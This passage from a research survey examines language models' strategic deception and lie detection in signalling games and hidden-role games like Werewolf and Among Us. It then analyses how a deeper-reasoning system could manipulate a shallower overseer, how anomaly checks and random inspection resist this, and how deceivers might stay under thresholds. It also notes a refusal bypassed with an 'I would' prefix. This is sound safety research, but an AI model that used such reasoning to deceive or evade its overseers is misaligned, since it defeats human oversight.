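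Even level 1 may overstate how much the senders were thinking about the receiver. Most of the messages were bare numbers, and an adviser who replies "0.62" may mean "choose 0.62". That would be a recommendation rather than a lie, and the sender could make it without considering what the receiver believes. The models added the bias even when told that honesty was important, which supports this reading. Telling the sender that the receiver subtracts the bias would help test it. A sender working out a best reply would then add the bias twice, while one stating its preferred action would still add it once.

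### Whether the advisers could have been vaguer

The researchers tested whether the models could follow the equilibrium by telling them how many intervals it has and leaving them to work out the boundaries. In a control, they told the models two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. The table shows how often each model's message stated an interval from the true equilibrium, with the range across the four biases.

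| Model | Correct number of intervals | Impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | 0% | 0% |

The four reasoning models often found the right intervals, and the other models never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the impossible number in the prompt and gave the true equilibrium, so it must have done more than follow the instruction. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker. The model may have calculated the boundaries or applied a standard formula to whatever number the prompt gave.

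The researchers nearly missed GPT-5.5's success because their original scoring program took the first number in each message. It treated "Interval 7" as the value 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51. By that measure GPT-5.5 hardly divided the range, although 80 per cent of its messages at the lowest bias gave a correct interval. The researchers found the mistake by checking the text of the messages.

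A model could find the equilibrium by knowing the textbook solution, without working through any chain of replies. Level-2 reasoning leads a sender in this game to report a higher number, not an interval. The hint test therefore shows that some models can be strategically vague, but not how many steps they can reason through when they lie.

It also can't show that honesty held the models back, because a model with no scruples would have had good reason to behave the same way. Against this receiver, following the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's loss in equilibrium is more than three times its loss from revealing the number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models could be strategic but were not inclined to be, though they acknowledge that being vague would not have helped the sender.

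### Messages between models

In two 2026 studies, models both sent and received messages. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) extended this to four games, including the stag hunt. Both studies used the same four open models, Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

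In the larger study's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Promises shouldn't change what a selfish player does in a single-round game, but repeated play gives players a reason to keep them.

Messages reduced the share of rounds in which a player switched action from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent, averaged over the four games. The models also cooperated more, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round, depending on the game.

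Much of the change came from Qwen and Granite, which switched action more than 90 per cent of the time without messages. They did so even in a game where one action is always better, so their switching was hardly strategic, and the messages may mainly have reduced this habitual switching. Lorè and colleagues also replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text and recalculated the model's choice. Qwen was the only model whose play was clearly steadier with the real message than with plain unrelated text.

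The evidence is less clear on whether the receivers discounted what they heard. All four models interpreted messages differently depending on the partner's last move. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a selfish message made Gemma's play about 12 percentage points less steady after the partner had cooperated, and about 24 points steadier after the partner had defected. But these figures measure how often Gemma would switch, so they don't show whether it believed a defector's promise less than a cooperator's.

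Lore and Heydari told their models to treat the other player's statements with caution, but messages still made cooperation significantly steadier in 17 of 24 combinations of model and setting. The instruction may have had little effect, or the models may have doubted the messages and settled into a pattern anyway.

Neither study reports how often players broke their promises, or whether receivers relied on promises more than the senders' record justified. Cai and Wang could show that people trust too much because they compared how receivers responded to messages with how informative those messages were. Without that comparison for language models, we can't assign these receivers a level. Wang and colleagues sorted human senders into level-k types, but neither study did this for the models.

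### Honesty or shallow reasoning

Developers train chatbots to be honest, which makes a truthful sender hard to classify. A level-0 sender tells the truth because it doesn't consider the receiver. A model trained not to lie may predict exactly what a lie would achieve and still tell the truth. A level-k analysis would put both at level 0 and so underestimate what the trained model could do if something overrode its training.

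In Hagendorff's experiment, ChatGPT tended to refuse the room stories, replying that it wouldn't assist in illegal activities. When Hagendorff added an instruction to begin the answer with "I would", ChatGPT gave the deceptive answer 90 per cent of the time. The instruction changed only ChatGPT's willingness to answer, since it contained no new information about the burglar.

Taylor and Bergen's moral reminder works in the opposite direction. It left the payoffs and the other player unchanged, so a fall in lying is better explained by less willingness to lie than by shallower reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's lies fell from 23 to none, but Llama 3 70B's fell only from 71 to 58, so a single reminder can't reliably separate the two explanations for every model.

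A model's answers to Hagendorff's two burglar tasks are more informative together than either is alone, because the best message is a lie in one task and the truth in the other.

| Sender | Burglar with no suspicion | Burglar who expects a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, or always honest | Truth | Truth |
| Always level 1 | Lie | Lie |
| Always level 2 | Truth | Truth |
| One level above the burglar | Lie | Truth |

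A model that tells the truth to the suspicious burglar may not have reasoned two steps, since an honest model would do the same. But reluctance to lie can't explain a failure there, because the best message is true. GPT-4 still lied to the suspicious burglar in more than a quarter of cases, probably because it reasoned incorrectly. It gave the deceptive answer almost every time in the first-order stories, so its overall pattern is closest to the last row.

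It also helps to ask the model about the receiver when requesting a message. If a model correctly predicts that a lie would work and then tells the truth, it has done the reasoning but not acted on it. Hagendorff tested both, but in separate stories. Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked their models which action each player would prefer, and the reasoning models got both answers right in 41 of 45 trials. The researchers didn't ask what the receiver would do after reading a particular message, which a level-1 liar needs to predict.

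Testing models as receivers would keep a reluctance to lie from affecting the result, because disbelieving someone is not dishonest. In the adviser game, an experimenter could tell the model the sender's bias and show it a report. The number of times the model subtracted the bias would then give its level. Training a model to be agreeable might still distort the result by making it too trusting.

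## Lying and catching liars in games with hidden roles

In games with hidden roles, some players have to lie throughout a conversation while the others try to work out who is lying. Researchers use these games to study whether language models detect deception as well as they produce it.

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves and know each other. The villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half the survivors. Some versions add a Seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. Among Us is similar, but the killers are called impostors, and the innocent players, called crewmates, move around a map and can also win by finishing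 tasks there.

### One accusation, three depths

O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, describes an exchange from an early game of this kind. Lena has killed Bryce in front of Sally, while Tim saw nothing. Sally tells the others what she saw. Lena replies that she was in the bathroom and that Sally is trying to frame her. Tim could think about this at several depths:

- First-order: Lena wants to survive the vote, so she would deny the murder whether or not she did it.
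- Second-order: Lena expects me to sympathise with the victim of a frame-up, so she is playing that part.
- Third-order: Sally knows I expect a killer to avoid attention, so she may have killed Bryce herself and spoken up to look innocent.

Each thought takes one more person's mind into account. The third is about what Sally believes Tim believes about a killer's aims, and it leads to the wrong person. These orders of reasoning correspond only loosely to the levels used elsewhere, because a level also requires a best reply at every step.

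In the game, Tim said he found Sally convincing. That is consistent with the first two thoughts, but a player who trusts any confident accusation could have said the same. A vote is therefore as ambiguous about a player's depth of reasoning as a single lie in the coin game.

### Eyewitnesses in an early game

O'Gara's players were GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One player was the killer, and the others had to either find a key and escape from a house or vote to banish the killer. Discussion helped the innocent players overall. When Curie played every role, the players banished the killer in 55 per cent of games with discussion and 33 per cent without it.

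However, the killer's denials seem to have misled some players who had seen the murder. Eyewitnesses played by Curie voted for the killer 82 per cent of the time without discussion and 70 per cent with it. Those played by GPT-3.5 always voted correctly, whatever the killer said.

O'Gara concluded that more advanced models deceive better, because the more advanced of two killers escaped banishment more often in 18 of 24 comparisons. On average, players banished the two GPT-3 models in 57 per cent of the games in which they were killers, and the two newer models in 30 per cent. But detection improved too. As innocent players, the two GPT-3 models banished the killer in 32 per cent of games, while the newer models did so in 55 per cent. So this early experiment gives little reason to think that lying improves faster than detection.

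### Scoring single statements

Whether players banish a killer is a crude measure of lie detection, because banishment takes several correct votes. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) instead scored individual statements in 100 games, each with two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. After each public statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive. The other players also judged it and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

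Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31 per cent of their turns. Observers flagged 48 per cent of the deceptive statements (recall), and 72 per cent of the statements they flagged were deceptive (precision). Their overall accuracy was 52 per cent.

The 31 per cent is hard to reconcile with the breakdown by role. Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76 per cent), and Villagers labelled 107 of 150 (71 per cent). The breakdown covers only 324 statements, about as many as ten games would produce, although Agarwal and colleagues report more than 7,000 in total.

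Villagers have little reason to lie, so the label must cover much more than lying. It includes omissions, and some Villagers applied it to their own hedging. In a separate count by type, only 28 of 710 statements were fabrications. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that impostors in Among Us mostly equivocated instead of stating falsehoods.

The precision figure looks good only because so many statements were labelled deceptive. About 72 per cent of the observers' judgements were of these statements, so flagging statements as deceptive at random would have given a precision of about 72 per cent. The observers would have been more accurate if they had called every statement deceptive. They flagged 57 per cent of deceptive statements and 44 per cent of honest ones, according to the raw counts, which don't quite match the reported percentages.

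A fairer measure is the probability that a deceptive statement gets a higher suspicion score than an honest one. This was between 0.55 and 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But observers' suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52 to 62 per cent as the games went on, while their suspicion of Villagers stayed flat.

These players were clearly poor at detecting deception. Agarwal and colleagues start from the hypothesis that models improve faster at deception than at detecting it, but their experiment can't test this because they don't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

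### Are models harder to catch than people?

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the transcript of each game up to a certain day, with the roles removed, and asked it to name the two Mafia members. The table shows how often it named at least one of them.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
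|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 62.5% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people. But the overall difference is small given how few games were played, especially since the total counts most games three or four times. On day 4, people did better than the models, although only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

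The transcripts also differed greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged 6, so a typical model game ran to almost 30,000 words and a typical human game to about 430. Kao and colleagues doubt that length hurt the detector's performance, because it improved with more days of play. But each extra day also adds votes and deaths, which are themselves useful evidence.

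The Mafia and the bystanders in the GPT-4o games were also copies of the same model, so they may have written alike. If innocent and guilty players sound the same, a detector will struggle to tell them apart even when the guilty players don't lie well.

### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

The best-known evidence that models deceive better than they detect deception comes from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), who had 18 models play 2,054 games of *Among Us*, each with two impostors and five crewmates. They used Elo ratings, like those in chess, to score each model's deception from its games as an impostor and its detection from its games as a crewmate.

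For an impostor rated R facing crewmates with an average rating of C, the expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, the rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1600 facing crewmates who average 1500 has a 64 per cent expected chance of winning, so it gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss.

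Reasoning models had much higher deception ratings than other models, but about the same detection ratings as smaller models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

The deception and detection ratings both depend only on who wins. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by surviving until the time limit. An impostor is also half of its team, while a crewmate is one of five, so one good detector changes the result less than one good liar does. We would therefore expect detection ratings to vary less than deception ratings, even if the models differed equally in both skills.

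A more recent study, *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found no such split. Its version of Among Us, built in Minecraft, required models to move, chase and hide as well as talk. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates.

### Training a detector on nested reasoning

If detectors fail because they don't consider what the liar wants them to believe, training them to consider it should help. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a data set for this training from 250 games of a simplified Avalon. Two of the five players are Evil and can make a team's quest fail. A Good player, the Investigator, has to name both Evil players.

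A program generated the record of teams, votes and quests. Language models then wrote 4,000 statements for the players, nearly all of them to fit one of 37 assigned tactics, such as cherry-picking or accusing the accuser. The data set also has 1,000 statements by the Investigator, each with a trace of the reasoning behind it. For each player, the trace gives the case for their being Good or Evil, a level of suspicion and what that player believes. For strong suspects, it adds a second-order belief. In one trace, for example, the Investigator infers that a suspect expects the confusion after a failed quest to delay any accusation.

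By the end of the game, the pair named in the traces is exactly right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. This overstates how well the reasoning worked. GPT-5.4 wrote two traces for each round without seeing the roles, and a second model that could see them chose between the two. In 79 per cent of cases both traces passed every check, and the second model picked the one closer to the truth.

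Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate the traces, then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers. They also trained some versions to label the other players' tactics. The table shows the share of 25 new games in which the detector named exactly the right pair.

| Version | Untrained | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, original rewards | 24% | 36% | 33% |
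| Traces, revised rewards | 24% | 39% | 64% |
| Traces and tactics, original rewards | 48% | 52% | 48% |
| Traces and tactics, revised rewards | 48% | 48% | 72% |

The best version solved 18 games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16. That is impressive for such a small model. The result doesn't show that the nested beliefs helped, because every trained version learned to write them, and Saad and colleagues didn't train one without them.

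Imitating the traces helped only a little. The large gains came with the revised rewards, and the two checks that changed seem to be the cause. A detector could pass the old checks without identifying anyone. The new ones scored whether it judged each player correctly and whether it suspected the Evil players more than the Good ones. Both sets of rewards treated second-order beliefs the same way, so those beliefs can't explain the difference.

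In each trace, the detector writes its level of suspicion first and adds a second-order belief only for players it already strongly suspects. Within a round, the second-order belief therefore explains a suspicion more than it produces one. It could still help in the next round, when the detector sees its earlier traces. Testing this would require repeating the training with the second-order beliefs deleted.

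The skill may not carry over well to human liars either. In 20 games between people, the trained versions named the right pair in 20 to 47 per cent of games, while the untrained model did so in 20 or 40 per cent, depending on the prompt. The trained versions' round-by-round guesses did improve.

### Whether detectors reason one level too shallowly

Saad and colleagues argue that a deceiver works one order of belief above its target, so a detector has to model how the deceiver is modelling it. There is only weak evidence that language models are bad at catching liars because they stop reasoning one step too soon.

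In the coin game, a receiver who reasons one level below the sender is wrong every time. A detector consistently one level below the liars would either believe nearly everyone or trust liars more than honest players. The observers in WOLF instead flagged about half of all statements and were right slightly more often than chance. A mixture of levels could produce this result, but so could guesswork.

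Liars also start with more information, an advantage separate from depth of reasoning. A werewolf knows who the werewolves are and can claim to be a villager after thinking only one step ahead, while a villager has to work out the roles from talk and votes, which may not provide enough evidence. In the Avalon data, the quest results alone identified the Evil pair in only 12 of 250 games. In *Hoodwinked*, GPT-3.5 players who witnessed the murder, and so knew as much about it as the killer did, always voted correctly.

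Trusting people is also often sensible. In a game with eight players and two werewolves, a villager has five allies among the seven other players. Suppose those allies are right 60 per cent of the time when they accuse someone, werewolves never accuse each other, and everyone is equally likely to speak up. An accusation from a player the villager knows nothing about then raises the chance that the accused is a werewolf from 29 to 43 per cent. It is therefore reasonable for the villager to become more suspicious of the accused, even though the accuser may be a werewolf.

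Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of trust directly in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* They showed 40 open models 1,224 accusations and expressions of suspicion from Werewolf games, always from a villager's point of view. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), then reported how much the message changed its view. The table gives the average change in suspicion of the accused when the accuser was in fact a werewolf.

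| Model's earlier view of the accuser | Models up to 4 billion parameters | Models of 30 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.72 | +1.00 |
| Neutral | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| Distrusted | +0.30 | −0.12 |

The small models shifted towards believing the accusation even when they distrusted the accuser, much as a level-0 receiver would. The large models shifted slightly the other way and became more suspicious of the accuser, as we would expect at level 1. Among these models, the larger ones were also better at telling werewolves from villagers before the message.

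Trusted werewolves were about as persuasive as trusted villagers, with average changes of 0.96 and 0.94. Yang and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but the models couldn't see the roles. A model that trusted two players equally had no reason to treat their accusations differently unless something they said revealed that one was a werewolf. If the model made a mistake, it did so earlier, when it decided to trust a werewolf.

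### What a win rate can show

Players can win every game with very shallow reasoning. In *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026), GPT-4.1 played every role in 11 ordinary games of Werewolf, and the villagers won them all. They could have done so just by voting out whoever looked most suspicious. Mittal then added a Jester, who wins only by being voted out and so tries to look guilty. The villagers' win rate fell to 35 per cent.

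This is good evidence that the 11 wins didn't depend on much thought about other players' aims. The fall is harder to interpret, because the Jester also gives the villagers worse evidence. When another model read the finished games and guessed the roles, it identified the Jester 25 per cent of the time, no better than chance, so even a villager who reasoned perfectly might have struggled.

A werewolf knows its partner, so any other player who looks guilty must be an innocent villager or the Jester, and voting out the Jester loses the game. Although the prompt included a warning about this, GPT-4.1's werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60 to 70 per cent of games. They had better information than the villagers and still reasoned too shallowly, so playing the deceiver is not evidence of deeper reasoning.

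Win rates also depend on factors other than the players' reasoning. In WOLF, Werewolves won 70 per cent of games and Villagers 10 per cent. Mittal adapted WOLF's software but left out the Seer and added villagers. In the Minecraft game, GPT-4.1-mini's impostors won 40 per cent of games when they could see the whole map. With only a first-person view, they killed nobody and won none of their five games. Ahn and colleagues also found that physical deception, such as pretending to do tasks, separated winning models from losing ones more clearly than anything the models said.

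A win rate can show that a player isn't using a particular strategy if the game ensures that the strategy loses, as the Jester game does for always voting out the most suspicious player. It can also show that a change in prompt or training helped, if everything else stayed the same. But it can't show a player's level of reasoning, because it also depends on persuasion, information, teammates and luck.

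To measure an impostor's level of strategic reasoning, an experimenter could keep the model, roles and evidence the same and change only what the crewmates expect. The prompt could, for example, tell the impostor that the crewmates have learned to distrust whoever makes the first accusation, and ask it to predict their votes before it speaks. An impostor that predicts an early accusation will backfire, and waits, has adjusted to its listeners. The predictions would also separate an impostor that misjudges the votes from one that predicts them correctly and accuses someone anyway, which a win rate would not do.

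## Whether an overseer one level too shallow can be exploited

In the coin game, a receiver one level below the sender guesses wrong every time. An overseer usually watches a system for much longer than one message, but Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* that more watching doesn't solve the problem, because a shallow agent cannot represent what a deeper one is doing. They also propose a defence that doesn't require deeper reasoning. The journal version, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), tests this defence in more detail.

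### Why a shallow agent can't model a deeper one

The argument is about agents that keep a list of possible opponents and use evidence to work out which one they face. An agent with a depth of mentalising (DoM) of k lists only opponents at k − 1. To include an opponent as deep as itself, it would need to model that opponent's model of it, which would have to contain the agent's own model of the opponent, and so on without end.

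Evidence can only shift probability among the opponents on the agent's list of possible opponents. If the real opponent isn't on the list, the agent may become very confident in the wrong one. Alon and colleagues conclude that shallow agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition. The journal version sets four conditions for deception: the deceiver does at least as well as it could by any other means, the victim comes to believe something false about the deceiver, the victim acts worse as a result, and the deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim. The last condition rules out deceiving an equally deep opponent. But a werewolf who claims to be a villager can fool a villager who reasons just as deeply, because the villager doesn't know the roles.

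According to the argument, a shallow agent can't completely simulate a deeper opponent. It could still suspect that someone is lying, or remember how liars behaved in the past.

### Twelve rounds of offers

The main simulation is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, the sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, the sender keeps the rest, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

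The receiver is at DoM(0), which is level 1. It considers three possible senders, all at level 0. One makes offers at random. The other two start with offers close to zero and raise them after a refusal, but one tries to keep at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5.

The receiver should turn down low offers from a sender that responds to refusals, to push later offers up. Refusing a random sender's offers doesn't raise later ones, so the receiver should accept everything and average 0.5 a round.

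The deceiver is at DoM(1), or level 2, and can simulate the receiver exactly. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the two responsive senders would almost never make. The receiver decides that the sender is random and starts accepting everything. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply.

The receiver continued to believe that the sender was random through all 12 rounds. On average, a deceiver who wanted to keep at least 0.1 kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and one who wanted to keep at least 0.5 kept 70 per cent more.

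A long run of low offers didn't change the receiver's mind because a random sender is equally likely to produce any exact sequence of offers, so no sequence counts against that explanation more than any other. A random sender would make ten offers in a row of 0.3 or less only about once in 25,000 attempts, but the receiver misses this because it only compares the three senders with one another and never considers whether all three fit badly.

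### A bluff and a deeper reply

A second game, in an appendix to the preprint, has deceivers on both sides. A row player picks top or bottom while a column player picks left, middle or right. One of two payoff tables applies for all 12 rounds, and the row player may know which. The tables show the row player's points, and the column player loses whatever the row player gains.

| Row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
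|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table A, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table B, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table B, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player who doesn't think about the column player picks top in table A, which averages 2 points against a random column, and bottom in table B. A DoM(0) column player can therefore treat top as a sign of table A and pick middle, which loses no points.

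A DoM(1) row player exploits this by starting with bottom when table A applies. The column player then infers table B, picks left and loses 4. In the simulations, the row player finished 7 points ahead of the column player on average.

A DoM(2) column player expects the bluff and picks right, winning 2 points from a row player who picks bottom. The bluffer has no model of such an opponent, so it treats the surprising moves as noise and keeps losing.

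### Noticing that nobody on the list fits

Alon and colleagues give the shallow agent a way to notice that something is wrong without understanding what. After every round, the agent runs two checks on each opponent on its list.

The first check compares the opponent's behaviour with what each type would typically do. If a type's choices don't depend on earlier rounds, the agent can simply count them. It accepts the type if, for every action a,

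|f(a) − p(a)| ≤ δ · p(a)

where f(a) is how often the opponent has actually chosen a, p(a) is how often that type should choose it, and δ (delta) sets the tolerance. For example, suppose a type should pick top 80 per cent of the time and bottom 20 per cent, and δ is 0.25. The limits for top are 60 and 100 per cent, but those for bottom are 15 and 25 per cent. Both conditions have to hold, so the type passes only if the opponent has picked top between 75 and 85 per cent of the time.

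In the ultimatum game, offers can depend on earlier refusals, so the agent uses file compression instead. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type, compresses them with gzip and records how far each one shrinks. A repetitive sequence shrinks more than a varied one. The real sequence passes if its compression falls between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones. Here a larger δ makes the check stricter, because 0.1 accepts the middle 80 per cent and 0.3 only the middle 40 per cent.

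The second check is on the agent's own earnings. The agent simulates how much it would have earned so far against each type, and its real total has to fall between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. An unusually high total also fails the check, though a designer could easily change that.

If a type fails either check, the agent removes it from the list for the rest of the game. Once the list is empty, the agent ignores its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy.

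When one side's gain is the other's loss, that policy is minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. In table A, top never scores below 0 and bottom can score −2, so the outmatched bluffer goes back to top, which is also the honest choice. The DoM(2) column player's best reply is middle, and both players then score zero.

In the ultimatum game, the receiver refuses every offer from then on, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Refusing also lowers the receiver's own payoff, but it is meant to deter the sender, because a sender that can predict the receiver can also predict the retaliation.

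### Why knowing about the checks doesn't defeat them

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how both checks work. The deceiver still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and include enough good ones to keep the receiver's total within range, which reduced its gains. A deceiver that imitated randomness well enough to pass both checks indefinitely would leave the receiver with roughly the earnings the receiver expected.

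In one example, with δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent, and the deceiver eventually set off the earnings check. When δ was also 0.3, the deceiver who wanted to keep only 0.1 set off an alarm after six rounds.

This protection works because the harm is lost earnings, which build up gradually in a total the receiver can see. It would be much weaker if a single act could do most of the damage, or if the damage didn't show up in anything the overseer measured.

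### The cost of false alarms

Honest opponents also fail the checks. With ω at 0.1, a truly random sender has about a 20 per cent chance of falling outside the earnings range in any round because of where the limits are set. The agent repeats the check every round and never puts a type back on the list, so the chance that it has wrongly ruled out a type grows with each round.

The probability of wrongly ending a game with a random sender was close to 1 with strict settings and below one half with both settings at 0.1, the loosest that Alon and colleagues tried. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive and suggest replacing its pass-or-fail result with a measure of confidence.

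The table shows the receiver's approximate earnings per round. The first two rows come from the simulations, and the last is a calculation for a simpler rule.

| Receiver's strategy | Random sender | Deceiver who wants to keep 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust its beliefs | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Run both checks, at the best settings | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Refuse every offer below 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The settings that worked best against the deceiver differed from those that worked best with a random sender. Even if a single setting could achieve both figures in the second row, the checks would gain the receiver 0.1 a round against deceivers and lose it 0.1 a round with random senders, so they would raise its earnings only if more than half of all senders were deceivers.

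Against the deceiver who wanted to keep 0.5, the checks usually left the receiver with less than 0.1 a round, and the deceiver lost a lot too. The defence therefore made the outcome fairer partly by lowering both players' payoffs, which may be acceptable if the threat of checks deters deceivers.

The simple rule in the last row does better in theory. If the sender knows that the receiver will refuse anything below 0.4, either deceiver's best offer is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for itself. With a random sender, the receiver accepts seven of the 11 possible offers and averages 0.45.

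This receiver holds no beliefs about the sender. It has to stick to its rule even when it thinks no better offer is coming, and it has to choose a sensible minimum, because a minimum of 0.6 would drive away the sender who wants to keep 0.5. The original receiver lost so much because it acted on its inferences about the sender, which a deeper sender could control.

### What a deceiver has to know

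The deceiver in these simulations knows an unusual amount about the receiver. It knows that the receiver is at DoM(0), which senders the receiver considers possible, and how random the receiver's choices are.

Extra depth can backfire when a player doesn't know its opponent's depth. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) points out that players who reason to a limited depth must each estimate the other's depth to respond well. In the coin game, a sender two levels above the receiver loses every time, and the DoM(1) bluffer lost to a column player it had wrongly assumed was shallow.

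Language models seem unreliable at exploiting an overseer that reasons one level too shallowly, as GPT-5.4's poor estimates of its opponents' beliefs suggest. But an overseer shouldn't depend on such errors, because a system that interacts with the same overseer thousands of times has many chances to learn how that overseer responds.

Having the overseer reason as deeply as possible, just to be safe, would also be a mistake. Alon (2026) reports in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that too much reasoning about other minds produces something like paranoia, in which an agent reads too much into what others do. An overseer that reasoned this way would accuse honest systems.

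### Checks that need no depth

Random play protects a receiver in the coin game from a sender of any depth, and random inspection can protect an overseer in the same way. A deeper agent can work out how often the overseer inspects, but not which cases it will inspect. GPT-5 could partly predict the programmed employer in the inspection game, but it could not have predicted the choices of an employer that tossed a coin.

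Suppose a system gains 1 point from breaking a rule unnoticed and loses 9 points if the overseer catches it. If the overseer inspects a share p of all cases, breaking the rule is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 9

which means that p has to be below 10 per cent. An overseer who inspects 15 per cent of cases makes rule-breaking a losing bet at every depth of reasoning.

This calculation assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth and that the penalty influences the system's choices. These conditions are hard to meet with AI systems, but they don't depend on the overseer's depth.

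Outside evidence can remove the need to reason about the other player. In the game with two payoff tables, the researchers deliberately hid the scores until the end. If the column player had seen its score after the first round, it would have known which table applied, because playing Left, for example, loses 4 points in table A and none in table B. The bluff could then have worked for at most one round, even against a column player that didn't reason about the row player at all. The GPT-3.5 eyewitnesses in *Hoodwinked* also had outside evidence.

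A shallow agent can also learn what deceivers do without modelling why they do it. Suppose the receiver in the ultimatum game also considers a fourth sender that opens with 0.5 or more and then never offers more than 0.3. The receiver initially gives this sender a probability of 1 per cent and the random sender 99 per cent. If each sender chooses uniformly among the offers open to it, one generous offer followed by four low ones is enough to make the new sender more likely than the random one.

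The receiver can't derive this pattern by simulating a player that reasons more deeply than it does, so it would have to learn the pattern from past games, as Xie and colleagues' separate predictor did with k-ToM players. A list based on experience would need regular updating because deceivers can change their behaviour.

### How much each further step is worth

Simulations suggest that the advantage from each extra level of reasoning shrinks as the levels increase, so an overseer may not have to reason as deeply as the systems it watches.

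In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) tested every possible pairing of five kinds of player, from 0-ToM to 4-ToM (roughly levels 1 to 5), in two games. Each match lasted 512 rounds, and they repeated each pairing 500 times.

In hide-and-seek, the deeper player always did better. The 1-ToM player predicted the 0-ToM player's next move very well, while the 0-ToM player's own predictions were nearly always wrong. Alon and colleagues would expect this pattern.

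However, the deeper player won less as the gap between the players grew. A 4-ToM player's predictions are less accurate because it has to find out which of four kinds of opponent it faces. In these simulations, an overseer would therefore lose more to a system one level deeper than to one several levels deeper.

Devaine and colleagues also tested players who followed the equilibrium strategy, which in hide-and-seek means choosing at random. No other kind of player did better on average. When the researchers let successful players multiply, the random players still died out, because the k-ToM players earned more against one another. This result matters less for an overseer, because avoiding losses is more important to it than winning.

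The second game rewarded players for coordinating, although each preferred a different outcome. Reasoning beyond 2-ToM did not help, and a deeper partner did not harm the shallower player. A gap in depth is therefore dangerous only when the two sides want different things.

Other simulations gave broadly similar results. In *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), agents traded with one another. First-order theory of mind helped them make better trades, and second-order agents did better still because they considered what competitors might offer. Each order beyond the second brought less benefit. De Weerd and colleagues say this matches findings from more abstract games, such as the four competitive games in their earlier study, *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013).

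*Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game* (2015) studied pairs of agents who had to invent a way of communicating. First- and second-order reasoning could speed this up, but some pairs cooperated better when they reasoned at lower orders.

These results suggest that an overseer at about level 3 would get most of the benefit of depth. But the simulated players all learn in the same way and differ only in depth. Language models also differ in knowledge, memory and skill with words, so the returns to depth might be quite different for them.

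### Overseers with less skill

Some experiments have tested weaker language models as overseers of stronger ones. These experiments measure a gap in skill, which is easy to confuse with a gap in levels of strategic reasoning.

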